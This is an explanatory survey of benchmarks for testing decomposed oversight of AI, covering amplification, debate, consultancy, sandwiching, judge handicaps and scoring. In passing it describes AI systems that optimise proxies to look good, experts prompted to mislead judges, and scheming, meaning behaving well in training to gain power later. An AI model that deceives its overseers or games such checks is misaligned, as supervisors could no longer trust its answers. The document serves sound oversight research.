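# Benchmark tasks for testing whether decomposed oversight of AI reasoning scales

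## What a test of decomposed oversight consists of

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or fully check alone. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, in which people score or compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for supervision that would stay reliable after models reach and pass human-level performance. Decomposed oversight is one family of methods for this, which splits a hard question into smaller ones so that a judge who could not check the whole answer can check its parts.

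A program can provide a training signal for Go by scoring games, and a person can provide one for image recognition by labeling photographs, but neither can easily score a plan for a city's transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this example for tasks "beyond human scale". A planner's quick judgment may be far off, and waiting to see how the transit system performs takes about ten years. In practice, developers use a proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, and an AI that optimizes hard for the proxy may learn to make results look good without making them good.

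Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the non-profit research organisation Ought, described the supervisor's position in a 2019 talk. Suppose a supervisor asks experts whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert answers that the risks outweigh the benefits, another that the operation pays for itself within ten years. Both answers look fine to a layperson. The supervisor cannot judge them by results, because the outcome is years away and will be hard to interpret. The supervisor also cannot check all of the experts' reasoning, because the experts know more. Stuhlmüller also assumes, at least as a starting point, that the experts care only about the score the supervisor gives them.

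### Splitting a question

In 2019 Ought was collecting estimation questions to teach a language model how to split them into subquestions. One was "How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog?" Few people could say offhand whether the answer is closer to thirty million or thirty billion. Ought split the question into two subquestions, the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and divided the first by the second.

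A judge given only a number can do little to check it. After the split, the judge can look up how big the frog and a cell are, and ask whether dividing one by the other gives the number of cells. That last check is easy to forget, but both volumes could be right and the answer still wrong, for instance if fluid between the cells takes up much of the frog's body.

A question, its sub-questions and their sub-questions form a tree. The question about the frog's volume could be split again into questions about its length, width and height. A leaf is a question that somebody answers without splitting it further.

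Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done in many small, mostly self-contained pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment about what you could work out in 15 minutes at a computer. At first you work alone. Then you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Next, each copy gets 100 assistants of its own, which adds 10,000 more. The open question is which problems would stay out of reach however many layers were added. For example, learning a new field of physics seems hard to do in 15-minute pieces.

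Splitting a question helps a judge only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. The frog question is an easy case because its leaves can be looked up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a harder example, a safety assessment in which one sub-question is how much evidence a particular experiment provides about whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, behaving well in training to gain power later. Specialists may disagree about this piece even after the split. Splitting still helps if they judge the piece correctly more often than they would the whole assessment, but it is unknown how often that holds for this kind of research.

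### Producing an answer and judging one

Factored generation uses a tree to produce an answer. For example, one person estimates the frog's volume, another estimates the cell's, and a third divides. Factored evaluation starts from an expert's answer and uses the tree to judge it. Ought explains the difference with a grammar exercise in which a participant either lists all the nouns in a sentence (factored generation) or says which of two proposed answers is better (factored evaluation).

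Ought ran experiments of the generating kind until March 2019 and then switched to evaluation, for four reasons:

- Some experts, human or machine, can already give good answers. Rebuilding their ability out of small steps is wasted work if there is a way to judge what they produce.
- Checking is often easier than doing. It takes much less effort to confirm that a Sudoku solution is right than to find it.
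- Generating an answer to any interesting question took an extremely large tree. Ought could have let experts summarise whole branches and let adversaries choose which ones to open, but that design is already close to factored evaluation.
- A demonstration shows a model what to do without showing how bad a near miss is. Judgments of better and worse supply a reward that training can use.

Of these reasons, the point about existing experts is stronger now than in 2019, since models trained end to end can write difficult programs and answer graduate-level science questions without anyone splitting the task for them. The point about large trees is weaker than it looked, because Ought reported in the same update that its evaluation trees also grew too large. The Sudoku argument matters most, but whether checking is easier than doing depends on the task. It is plainly easier for Sudoku, but for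 an open-ended question, whether it is easier is close to being what a test has to find out.

### Amplification, debate and consultancy

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate an overseer who has copies of that model as helpers. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the overseer splits a question into sub-questions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. That makes it a slightly better helper, so the overseer can handle slightly harder questions, and the loop repeats. The model answers at random at first, which gives the overseer no useful help, but by the end of training it can answer the whole question without sub-questions. This works only if the overseer with several copies does better than one copy alone, though a small margin is enough. The 2018 experiments used algorithmic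 puzzles with a hand-written program as the overseer, so they could not show whether people can split real questions.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary between settings.

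Consultancy serves mainly as a baseline for debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had a single expert argue for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions and then decided. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, where one persuasive model talks to one person who cannot check its claims. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both this assigned version and an open one, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Consultancy is also closer to everyday life than debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

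Debate is related to decomposition because two debaters follow one disputed path through a tree, though nobody writes the tree out, while a full decomposition visits every branch. Suppose one debater says that the frog has thirty million cells and the other says thirty billion. If they agree on the frog's volume and on the division, they must disagree by a factor of a thousand about the volume of a cell. The judge then has to check only that leaf.

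With two leaves this saves very little, but the saving grows quickly as leaves are added. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. For the numbers up to 2^20, about a million, a full decomposition tests each one. In a debate, one agent states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent points to that half. The agent then splits it in the same way. After twenty halvings a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers up to 2^n, the tree has 2^n leaves and the debate needs about n rounds.

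In exchange, the judge has to rely on the opponent. If the opponent cannot tell which half is false, the debate goes down the wrong branch and the lie goes undetected, whereas someone who checked every leaf would find it. Irving and colleagues also say that the method works perfectly when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right result when a judge must weigh different kinds of evidence against each other. Ought used the same shortcut in a variant named Most Interesting Branch, in which the honest and the malicious expert explored a single path down the tree and deferred to each other on everything else.

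Two further differences matter when reading results. In amplification, each sub-question is answered by an independent copy of the model that is not assigned a side, whereas in debate the answers come from an agent committed to one side of the main question. A debate judge also usually reads the whole exchange, while in Ought's (2020) factored evaluation experiment on film reviews, each judge saw only one step of the argument.

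### The parts of a test

Decomposed oversight is meant for questions that the supervisor cannot answer, but an experimenter can only grade judges on questions with known answers. The usual workaround is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than an ordinary person but less capable than a specialist. Ordinary people try to get reliable work from the model without help from specialists, who only grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians would then grade the advice.

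Bowman and colleagues simplified this by using multiple-choice questions with trusted answers, so responses can be marked without a specialist. This is much cheaper, and most later tests do the same, but without specialists it is harder to measure the best performance anyone could have reached.

Nearly all tests of decomposed oversight have the same parts, which the table lists using the reading-comprehension study by Michael and colleagues as an example.

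| Part | What it is for | In the test by Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Something the expert can answer and the judge alone cannot | A hard question about a short story, with two possible answers |
| Answer key | Lets the experimenter mark the judge, who does not see it beforehand | The correct answers from an existing set of reading questions |
| Expert | The stronger party, whose answers need judging | People who had the whole story, many of them competitive debaters |
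| Handicapped judge | Stands in for a supervisor who knows less than the system | People who saw only the arguments and short quotations |
| Protocol | Sets who speaks, when, and what the judge sees | Debate between two experts, until the judge chose to stop |
| Comparison | Shows what the protocol adds | Consultancy, with the same total length allowed per round |

Either people or models can fill the roles of expert and judge. Kenton and colleagues used models for both, which let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls.

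A protocol that involves splitting must also specify who writes the split, because a dishonest expert who writes it can leave out the branch that would expose the error.

The expert also has to be wrong sometimes. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, a 2024 model chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who checked nothing would have scored above 90%.

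### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that decomposition "works" can mean that splitting helps a system solve a task, that splitting helps a judge check an answer, or that the help lasts as the expert improves. A good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

A test of factored generation measures whether splitting a task helps a system solve it, so it needs no judge or dishonest expert. The 2018 amplification puzzles test this. A system could become much more capable by splitting its work and still give answers that nobody can check, especially if, as in amplification, the finished model no longer shows the tree of subtasks.

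To test whether dividing the work helps a judge, an experimenter has to keep the answer fixed and change only how the judge examines it. In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) did this with attempts to replicate AI research papers. Human experts had already graded these attempts against long checklists. A model judged one submission on 116 criteria, either all in one call or divided among separate calls that each saw the full submission. Agreement with the experts was measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The single call reached 0.60 and the divided calls 0.79. Giving the single call as much computation as all the divided calls together did not help. In the same kind of test, a weaker model with a divided checklist (0.75) beat a stronger model judging everything at once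 (0.68), but the two were level when the stronger model got the full computation budget.

This is good evidence that a judge can have too much to check at once, but weaker evidence for decomposition in general, because the checklists already existed and nobody had to work out how to split a hard question. Finer splitting was not always better, since judgments agreed with the experts more closely when each call covered a group of 32 criteria than when it covered one. Dividing the work gave no benefit when a judge could check each item by reading it directly, as with a batch of code patches.

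Debate helps judges unevenly too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. Adding a critic improved on consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues also warn that when tests hide a text from the judge, some of the gain may come from debaters showing the judge the relevant passage rather than from better checking.

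For systems beyond human ability, the most important question is whether the help lasts as the expert gets stronger. A test with one expert and one judge can't show this, so the experimenter has to vary the expert's strength and measure how the judge's accuracy changes. Kenton and colleagues found that judges became somewhat more accurate as the debaters got stronger. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between the overseer and the system it oversees in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, it estimates that overseeing a stronger system through a chain of trusted models succeeds 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of three other oversight games. The rates are lower still for stronger systems.

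## How to set the judge's handicap, the baselines and the score

Whether a protocol looks useful can depend on how the experimenter weakens the judge and which baseline the protocol is compared with. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried, but on tasks with no hidden text, it gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Someone who saw only the comparison with consultancy would conclude that debate helps on every kind of task.

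### What the task has to supply

A usable task needs an answer key that the experimenter trusts. It also needs tempting wrong answers, because a judge who can spot the wrong answer by its style does not need the protocol. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write a wrong solution to each maths problem. They told it to match the format of the correct solution and to avoid absurd results, such as a negative height. Kenton and colleagues took the correct option and one random wrong option from existing multiple-choice questions, which takes less work but doesn't control how tempting the wrong option is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had specialists verify the answers, and reworded existing questions so that participants could not find them by searching for the text.

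The expert must also be more capable than the judge on these particular questions, which can be checked directly by having each answer them alone. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines capability by this accuracy, and counts a test as scalable oversight only if the judge is weaker than at least one of the two experts. General leaderboards are a poorer guide. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used them to pick strong debaters and weaker judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and acknowledge that this measure is limited.

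Decomposition in particular requires that someone can check the parts separately. In one question, Recchia and colleagues asked which of two sentences in Lojban, an invented language, means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in a single word, so the answer depends only on whether "klaku" or "krixa" means to cry, which can be looked up in a dictionary.

A task can have checkable parts that the protocol fails to find. In the same study, GPT-4 wrote participants a list of sub-questions to look up for each problem. Specialists thought only about 40% of these would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. Participants with the lists got 73% of the answers right, and those without them got 74%. It is hard to tell from such a result whether the task was unsuitable or the splitting was bad. An experimenter could find out by having a specialist write a good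 split for a sample of the questions.

Finally, the questions should be neither too easy nor too hard for the judge. A judge who is nearly always right alone has little to gain from the arguments, and one who can't follow them may do better without them. On Kenton and colleagues' tasks with no hidden text, both the weakest judge (a small model named Gemma 7B) and the strongest (the same model as the debaters) did better alone than after a debate.

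### Ways to handicap the judge

**Hidden text.** The expert reads a story or article, and the judge sees only arguments and short quotations. This handicap is easy to control, and giving the judge the full text shows how well they would do without the handicap. It imitates a supervisor who hasn't seen the evidence that the system has, but not one who sees everything and still can't understand it. Kenton and colleagues found that even weak judges did best when they had the article. Someone supervising a system that reasons better than they do has no equivalent text to consult.

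**Limited reading.** The judge gets a few minutes, or a fixed number of characters, for a text that takes much longer to read. This imitates a supervisor who can't check everything but could understand any part. Decomposition assumes this kind of supervisor, so the handicap suits it well, but it shows little about questions whose parts need expertise. The handicap also varies with the judge, since a fast reader may hardly notice the limit.

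**A missing tool.** The expert can use a tool that the judge can't, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that runs code. This imitates a system that can carry out checks its supervisor can't repeat. It is hard to design tasks where the tool makes a difference. Because Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some experts a calculator, they asked for wrong solutions with conceptual mistakes instead of arithmetic ones. A calculator doesn't reveal that somebody misread a problem, so the judge's lack of one probably made little difference.

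**Less knowledge.** People answer questions outside their own field. This handicap is the closest to the situation that matters, but it is hard to hold constant. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants without outside sources or AI got 55% of two-option questions right, where guessing gives 50%. In the second study, on questions from similar fields, ten people with about twenty minutes of web search and no AI averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had help from an AI. The comparison between studies is rough because the people and questions differed, but web search seems to have removed much of the handicap.

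**A smaller model** can judge a stronger one. This is cheap enough for thousands of questions, and it imitates a gap in general ability, but small models may not react to arguments as people do. Carro and colleagues had people and models judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. People went from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. GPT-5.2 went from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most settings, the models' accuracy did not improve by an amount comparable to people's.

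The two models started at about 85%, so they had far less room to improve than the people did. The people started below 50% because the design made about half of them begin with a false belief about the topic. The study therefore does not prove that models are worse at judging debates, but it is a good reason to repeat a result with human judges before claiming that a protocol helps people.

### Sandwiching

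Sandwiching needs no artificial handicap, because the model already has more knowledge than the people who supervise it. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra was most interested in "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice, for which no program can compute a good training signal. Go doesn't fit this description, even though programs play it better than people. In the post's comments, Cotra stressed that even data from specialists must stay out of training, because the supervisors of a system that outperforms every specialist will have no one more expert to consult.

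One commenter doubted that an experiment was needed to show how hard this is. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows what they want but not how contracts work, and the lawyer has the opposite problem. People have dealt with this for centuries, and the commenter thought they still had no good solution.

Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a repeated cycle. Non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably, and the researchers then use the specialists' grades to improve the method for the next round. The goal is a method that succeeds on the first attempt, since in real use there would be no grades to learn from. Their own experiment used no specialists and kept the model fixed, so participants could chat with it but not train it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) stays closer to Cotra's idea. A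 non-expert steers a model towards the document they have in mind, and an expert grades how well the final document matches that intent.

The 2022 experiment used two sets of four-option questions. Most MMLU questions come from practice exams, ranging from high school to professional level. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with help from a chat model and then another 100 without it. The model had 52 billion parameters and was often wrong.

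| Percent correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Skilled people (estimates from earlier papers) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points or more above both people alone and the model alone. This was encouraging because it had not been obvious that existing question sets could support a sandwiching experiment.

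The design makes the result look better than it is. In each group, one of the five people did far better than the rest without any help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues left both out of the results because sandwiching requires participants who do worse than the model, but they point out that leaving people out makes it harder to notice when the model's help fails. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. A real supervisor would not get this feedback. Even when the majority vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

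Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. This would fit the MMLU results, where people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The strategy raises the score without anyone catching a mistake, and it helps less as models come to know what people know. But people may also have had longer conversations about harder questions, so the pattern is not conclusive evidence that they used this strategy.

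Their own experiment made the strategy harder to use. They gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, chosen so that the model, GPT-3.5, got exactly three right when asked directly. People were right 71% of the time after chatting with the model, but would have reached 75% by asking it each question once and accepting its answer.

### Question sets that have become too easy

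When Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment, the model scored far below the 90% on MMLU that the benchmark's creators expected from a panel of specialists. Several models now score above 90%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score. Models caught up with specialists faster on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. When it came out in late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that models passed the specialists within about a year.

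*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used benchmarks for saturation, meaning that the leading models score so close together that the benchmark barely distinguishes them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts 29 of the 60 as having high or very high saturation. Benchmarks more than five years old were saturated more often than those under two years old (54.5% against 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. A recent release date is therefore weak evidence that a question set is still hard enough.

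A saturated benchmark no longer separates the top models, but it can still test oversight if there is a gap between the judge and the expert. A recent model acting as judge may answer nearly every question alone, which leaves no gap to measure. Human judges still have a handicap, because an ordinary person can't answer most professional exam questions. Hiding a story from the judge also still works, provided that a model acting as judge has not memorised it.

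In every case, the experimenter loses a supply of natural mistakes by the expert. The experimenter can ask the expert to defend a wrong answer, or use only the questions that the expert gets wrong. The second option is risky because errors in the answer key are concentrated among those questions. If an expert disagrees with the key on 5% of questions, and the key is wrong on 2%, up to two in five of the expert's apparent mistakes could be errors in the key.

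### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap recovered

The floor is the judge's accuracy alone, and the ceiling is the accuracy of someone without the handicap. Together they show how much of the handicap a protocol has made up for:

share of the gap recovered = (protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If judges score 50% alone and 74% with the protocol, and people without the handicap score 90%, the share of the gap closed is (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.6. A negative share means the protocol made judges worse. The share becomes unreliable when the gap is narrow. If judges score 85% alone and people without the handicap score 90%, one extra point of accuracy with the protocol adds 0.2 to the share.

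When the judge's handicap is a hidden text, both the floor and the ceiling are easy to measure. Kenton and colleagues had the same judge answer without the article for the floor and with it for the ceiling. Questions that depend on knowledge have no such natural ceiling. Bowman and colleagues took their ceilings from earlier papers, and the 90% for MMLU is an estimate of what a panel of specialists would achieve, since nobody had tested one.

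With those ceilings, people with the model recovered 0.55 of the gap on MMLU and 0.63 on QuALITY. Using majority votes for both the floor and the protocol changes the shares to 0.50 and 0.83. On MMLU, voting improved the final score but lowered the share, because it helped people without the model even more. The QuALITY ceiling is for a team of readers, so the vote is the fairer comparison there.

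The choice of floor matters as much. An overseer with access to an expert can always accept the expert's answer, so a protocol should beat the better of the judge alone and the expert alone. With that floor, the shares in the 2022 experiment drop to 0.40 and 0.37. The floor is hard to beat. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

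Experimenters can measure the floor with a separate group or by questioning the same judges before and after. Carro and colleagues questioned the same judges twice, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. Groups can also start with different scores. Their debate judges went from 41.3% to 57.6%, while their consultancy judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate looks about 19 points better when comparing the changes and about 9 points better when comparing the final scores, so a careful report would give both.

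### Why consultancy and plain accuracy mislead

Many debate experiments use assigned consultancy as their baseline, though beating it is not very impressive. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it is right only half the time, however good the consultant is. A debate judge always hears a case for the right answer, whereas a consultancy judge hears one only half the time. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy throughout, but they say consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

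Open consultancy is much harder to beat, because a consultant who chooses which answer to defend is usually right. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the consultant chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy by a modern frontier model.

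Open consultancy shows that accuracy is a flawed score, however, because a judge who follows the OpenTrust rule and always believes the expert can beat one who checks. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time. The trusting judge then scores 90%. A more careful judge who accepts 85% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones scores lower, at 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 84.5%.

A simple remedy is to report accuracy separately for the questions the expert got right and those it got wrong. Kenton and colleagues did this and found that judges in open consultancy did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, where a second debater argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Recchia and colleagues found that people who read an argument for each side were also more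 accurate when the model was wrong, with no clear change in their overall accuracy. For oversight of systems that may be dishonest, accuracy on the expert's wrong answers matters more, and an overall average can hide it almost completely.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring whether honesty pays for the expert. They run the protocol twice on a question with two possible answers. In one run the expert argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of, say, 0.8. In the other run the expert argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability of 0.6. The expert's score in each run is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the answer it defended. The agent score difference is the score for defending the truth minus the score for defending the falsehood:

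log 0.8 − log 0.6 = log (0.8 / 0.6) ≈ 0.29

The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because they come from separate runs. The judge in this example believes the expert both times, so it is right only half the time. The expert still did better by telling the truth, so training on this score would push it slightly towards honesty. Under OpenTrust the judge gives probability 1 in both runs, so the difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, no matter how accurate the judge appears.

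In a debate between two copies of the same model that speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same exchange whichever copy counts as "the expert", so the two probabilities add up to 1. The agent score difference then contains the same information as a score for the judge. The same is true when the judge answers alone. This allows a fair comparison between protocols with one expert, two experts or none.

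A logarithm goes to minus infinity when a probability reaches zero, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability, for the experiment. Their formula simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities. The example above would score 2 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.4, and the highest possible score is 2.

They tried the measure on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. The experts were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

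| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate performed best, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. The number of turns and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously made no significant difference. Converted back into probabilities, the judge's average confidence in the right answer was 81% alone and 86% after the best version of debate. A judge who starts at 81% isn't very handicapped, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions the judge could not have answered alone.

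The most striking result is that consultancy did much worse than a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that asking questions makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but some of the difference could come from a sentence in the consultant's prompt, which said that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct. The prompt for the debaters and the single argument did not include that sentence.

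Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe their experiment as small and demonstrative, and they list further limits. The experts were dishonest only because a prompt told them to be, so the results assume that current models can imitate a dishonest system reasonably well. A protocol that does well where an answer key exists may do worse where none does. The researchers also reported averages, although a single successful lie could cause a catastrophe, for example by letting vulnerable code through. A positive average can hide many questions on which lying scores better than honesty, so the results should also include the worst cases.

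### What the protocol costs

A protocol that recovers most of the gap may still be useless if it takes longer than removing the handicap. For example, under QuALITY's five-minute limit, a protocol that splits a story among six judges uses half an hour of human time, in which one person could have read the whole story and answered the question. The split saves no work on that story, but it can still be worth studying as a model of texts that nobody could read in full.

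The amount of human work and money needed varies widely between published tests. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues exchanged an average of 10.9 turns with the model for each MMLU question and 6.3 for each QuALITY question. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, participants spent about 7 minutes per question. In the second, they aimed for 20 minutes of research and earned $17.50 per question. With 106 participants answering 48 questions each, the total payment was about $89,000 before bonuses. These participants reached 73% to 74% accuracy, while accepting the model's answer every time would have given 75% without paying anyone.

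Extra judges also add to the human time required. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were quick to read, since each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Their best result with people, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from weighted voting by several judges, so each question took several times as much human attention as it would with a single judge. The fair comparison is with another use of the same total time, such as one judge who spends three times as long.

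Such comparisons are possible when a paper reports how many minutes the judge spent and how much text the judge read per question, alongside the share of the gap recovered. The paper should count model calls separately, because they keep getting cheaper while human time does not.

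## Algorithmic puzzles and planning problems

A program can compute the answer to an algorithmic puzzle, so an experimenter can mark thousands of answers with almost no effort. Many puzzles also divide neatly into smaller problems, which made them a natural first test of decomposition. Planning problems are closer to the work that people want to oversee, and a program can often check a plan too, but these problems are much harder to divide.

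### The five puzzles of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a set of facts, called the context, and questions about it. The context might be the links in a network, for example. The overseer never sees the whole context. It can look up single facts by asking primitive questions, which are always answered correctly, and it passes every other sub-question to the model being trained. The table describes the largest version of each puzzle.

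| Puzzle | Context | Question | Primitive questions | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ, a rule that rearranges 64 items | Where does item x end up after k applications of σ, for k from 2 to 63? | Where does σ send x? | Apply σ half as many times, then the same again, plus once more if k is odd |
| Sequential assignments | A lookup table f for pairs of numbers from 1 to 8, and 64 definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | How is x defined? What is f(a, b)? | Find the values of y and z, then look up f(y, z) |
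| Wildcard search | A function that gives −1, 0 or 1 for every string of six binary digits | What do the values add up to for all strings that match a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | What is the value for one string? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the two results |
| Shortest path | 64 points and 128 one-way links | How many links is it from x to y? What is the first point on the way? | What is a random neighbor of x? Is there a link from x to y? | Find the first point z on the way, ask for the distance from z to y, and add 1 |
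| Union find | 64 points in 8 separate networks, with one labeled point in each | What is the label in x's network? Which point lies on the way to it? How far is it? | What is a random neighbor of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label? | Find a point y on the way to the labeled point, then ask for the label in y's network |

Permutation powering is easy to work by hand. Suppose σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1, and the task is to find σ¹³(1), where 1 ends up after 13 applications. Since 13 is 6 + 6 + 1, the overseer can apply the 6th power twice and then do one lookup. Each 6th power is two 3rd powers, and each 3rd power takes three lookups.

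1. To find σ⁶(1), first find σ³(1). The lookups go 1 → 3 → 5 → 2. Then find σ³(2), which goes 2 → 7 → 1 → 3. So σ⁶(1) = 3.
2. Now find σ⁶(3). The first half goes 3 → 5 → 2 → 7 and the second goes 7 → 1 → 3 → 5. So σ⁶(3) = 5.
3. One more lookup sends 5 to 2, so σ¹³(1) = 2.

The answer is easy to confirm because these five items return to their places after every five applications. Thirteen applications therefore have the same effect as three, and three applications map 1 to 2.

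The full tree uses 13 lookups, the same number as applying σ thirteen times, so the split saves no work by itself. Christiano and colleagues note that none of the five splits is efficient as a program. Sequential assignments can be especially wasteful, since many later definitions may use the same variable and the tree recomputes its value each time. Training saves work because once the model can answer questions about 6th powers directly, the overseer needs only two answers from the model and one lookup to find a 13th power.

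### How the training worked

In real use the overseer would be a person, so Christiano and colleagues wanted to consult it as rarely as possible. They trained a second model to imitate it, and ran four processes at the same time:

1. The overseer answers some questions with the main model's help, and the system records every sub-question and answer.
2. The second model learns from these records which sub-questions the overseer asks and how it combines the answers.
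3. This imitation overseer answers many more questions, again with the main model's help.
4. The main model learns to give those answers directly.

Training started with contexts of size 8, which grew whenever the main model predicted at least 85% of the answers correctly. For permutations, the main model began by copying squares and cubes, which the overseer could work out without help.

The main model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. Training used 6,000 calls to the overseer for sequential assignments, 7,000 for permutation powering, 10,000 for wildcard search, 20,000 for union find and 24,000 for shortest path. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labeled examples.

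The two figures measure different things. Amplification also used a huge number of training examples, but the imitation overseer produced them, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Amplification needed less outside help, which is the right thing to reduce if people provide that help, although Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls.

Accuracy fell slightly with each added level of depth. The overseer needs several correct answers from one level down to answer a question, so a single mistake among them can make its answer wrong. The main model then learns to imitate the overseer's answers, but imperfectly, so accuracy drops a little more before the next level begins.

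### What the puzzles leave out

The experiments used a hand-written program as the overseer, so they could not test how well people split questions. Christiano and colleagues add that the experiments don't show whether a model could learn messier splits than the program's. The lookups were also always right, and nothing rewarded the model for giving false answers.

Another convenience is that every sub-question is known in advance. This matters because the training questions have to include the sub-questions as well as the questions that people care about. If k were equally likely to be any number from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would concern the 2nd or 3rd power, on which all the higher powers depend. Christiano and colleagues used their knowledge of the sub-questions to raise this share to about 20%, by choosing the length of k in binary digits first. For a real task, somebody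 would have to guess what the sub-questions would be.

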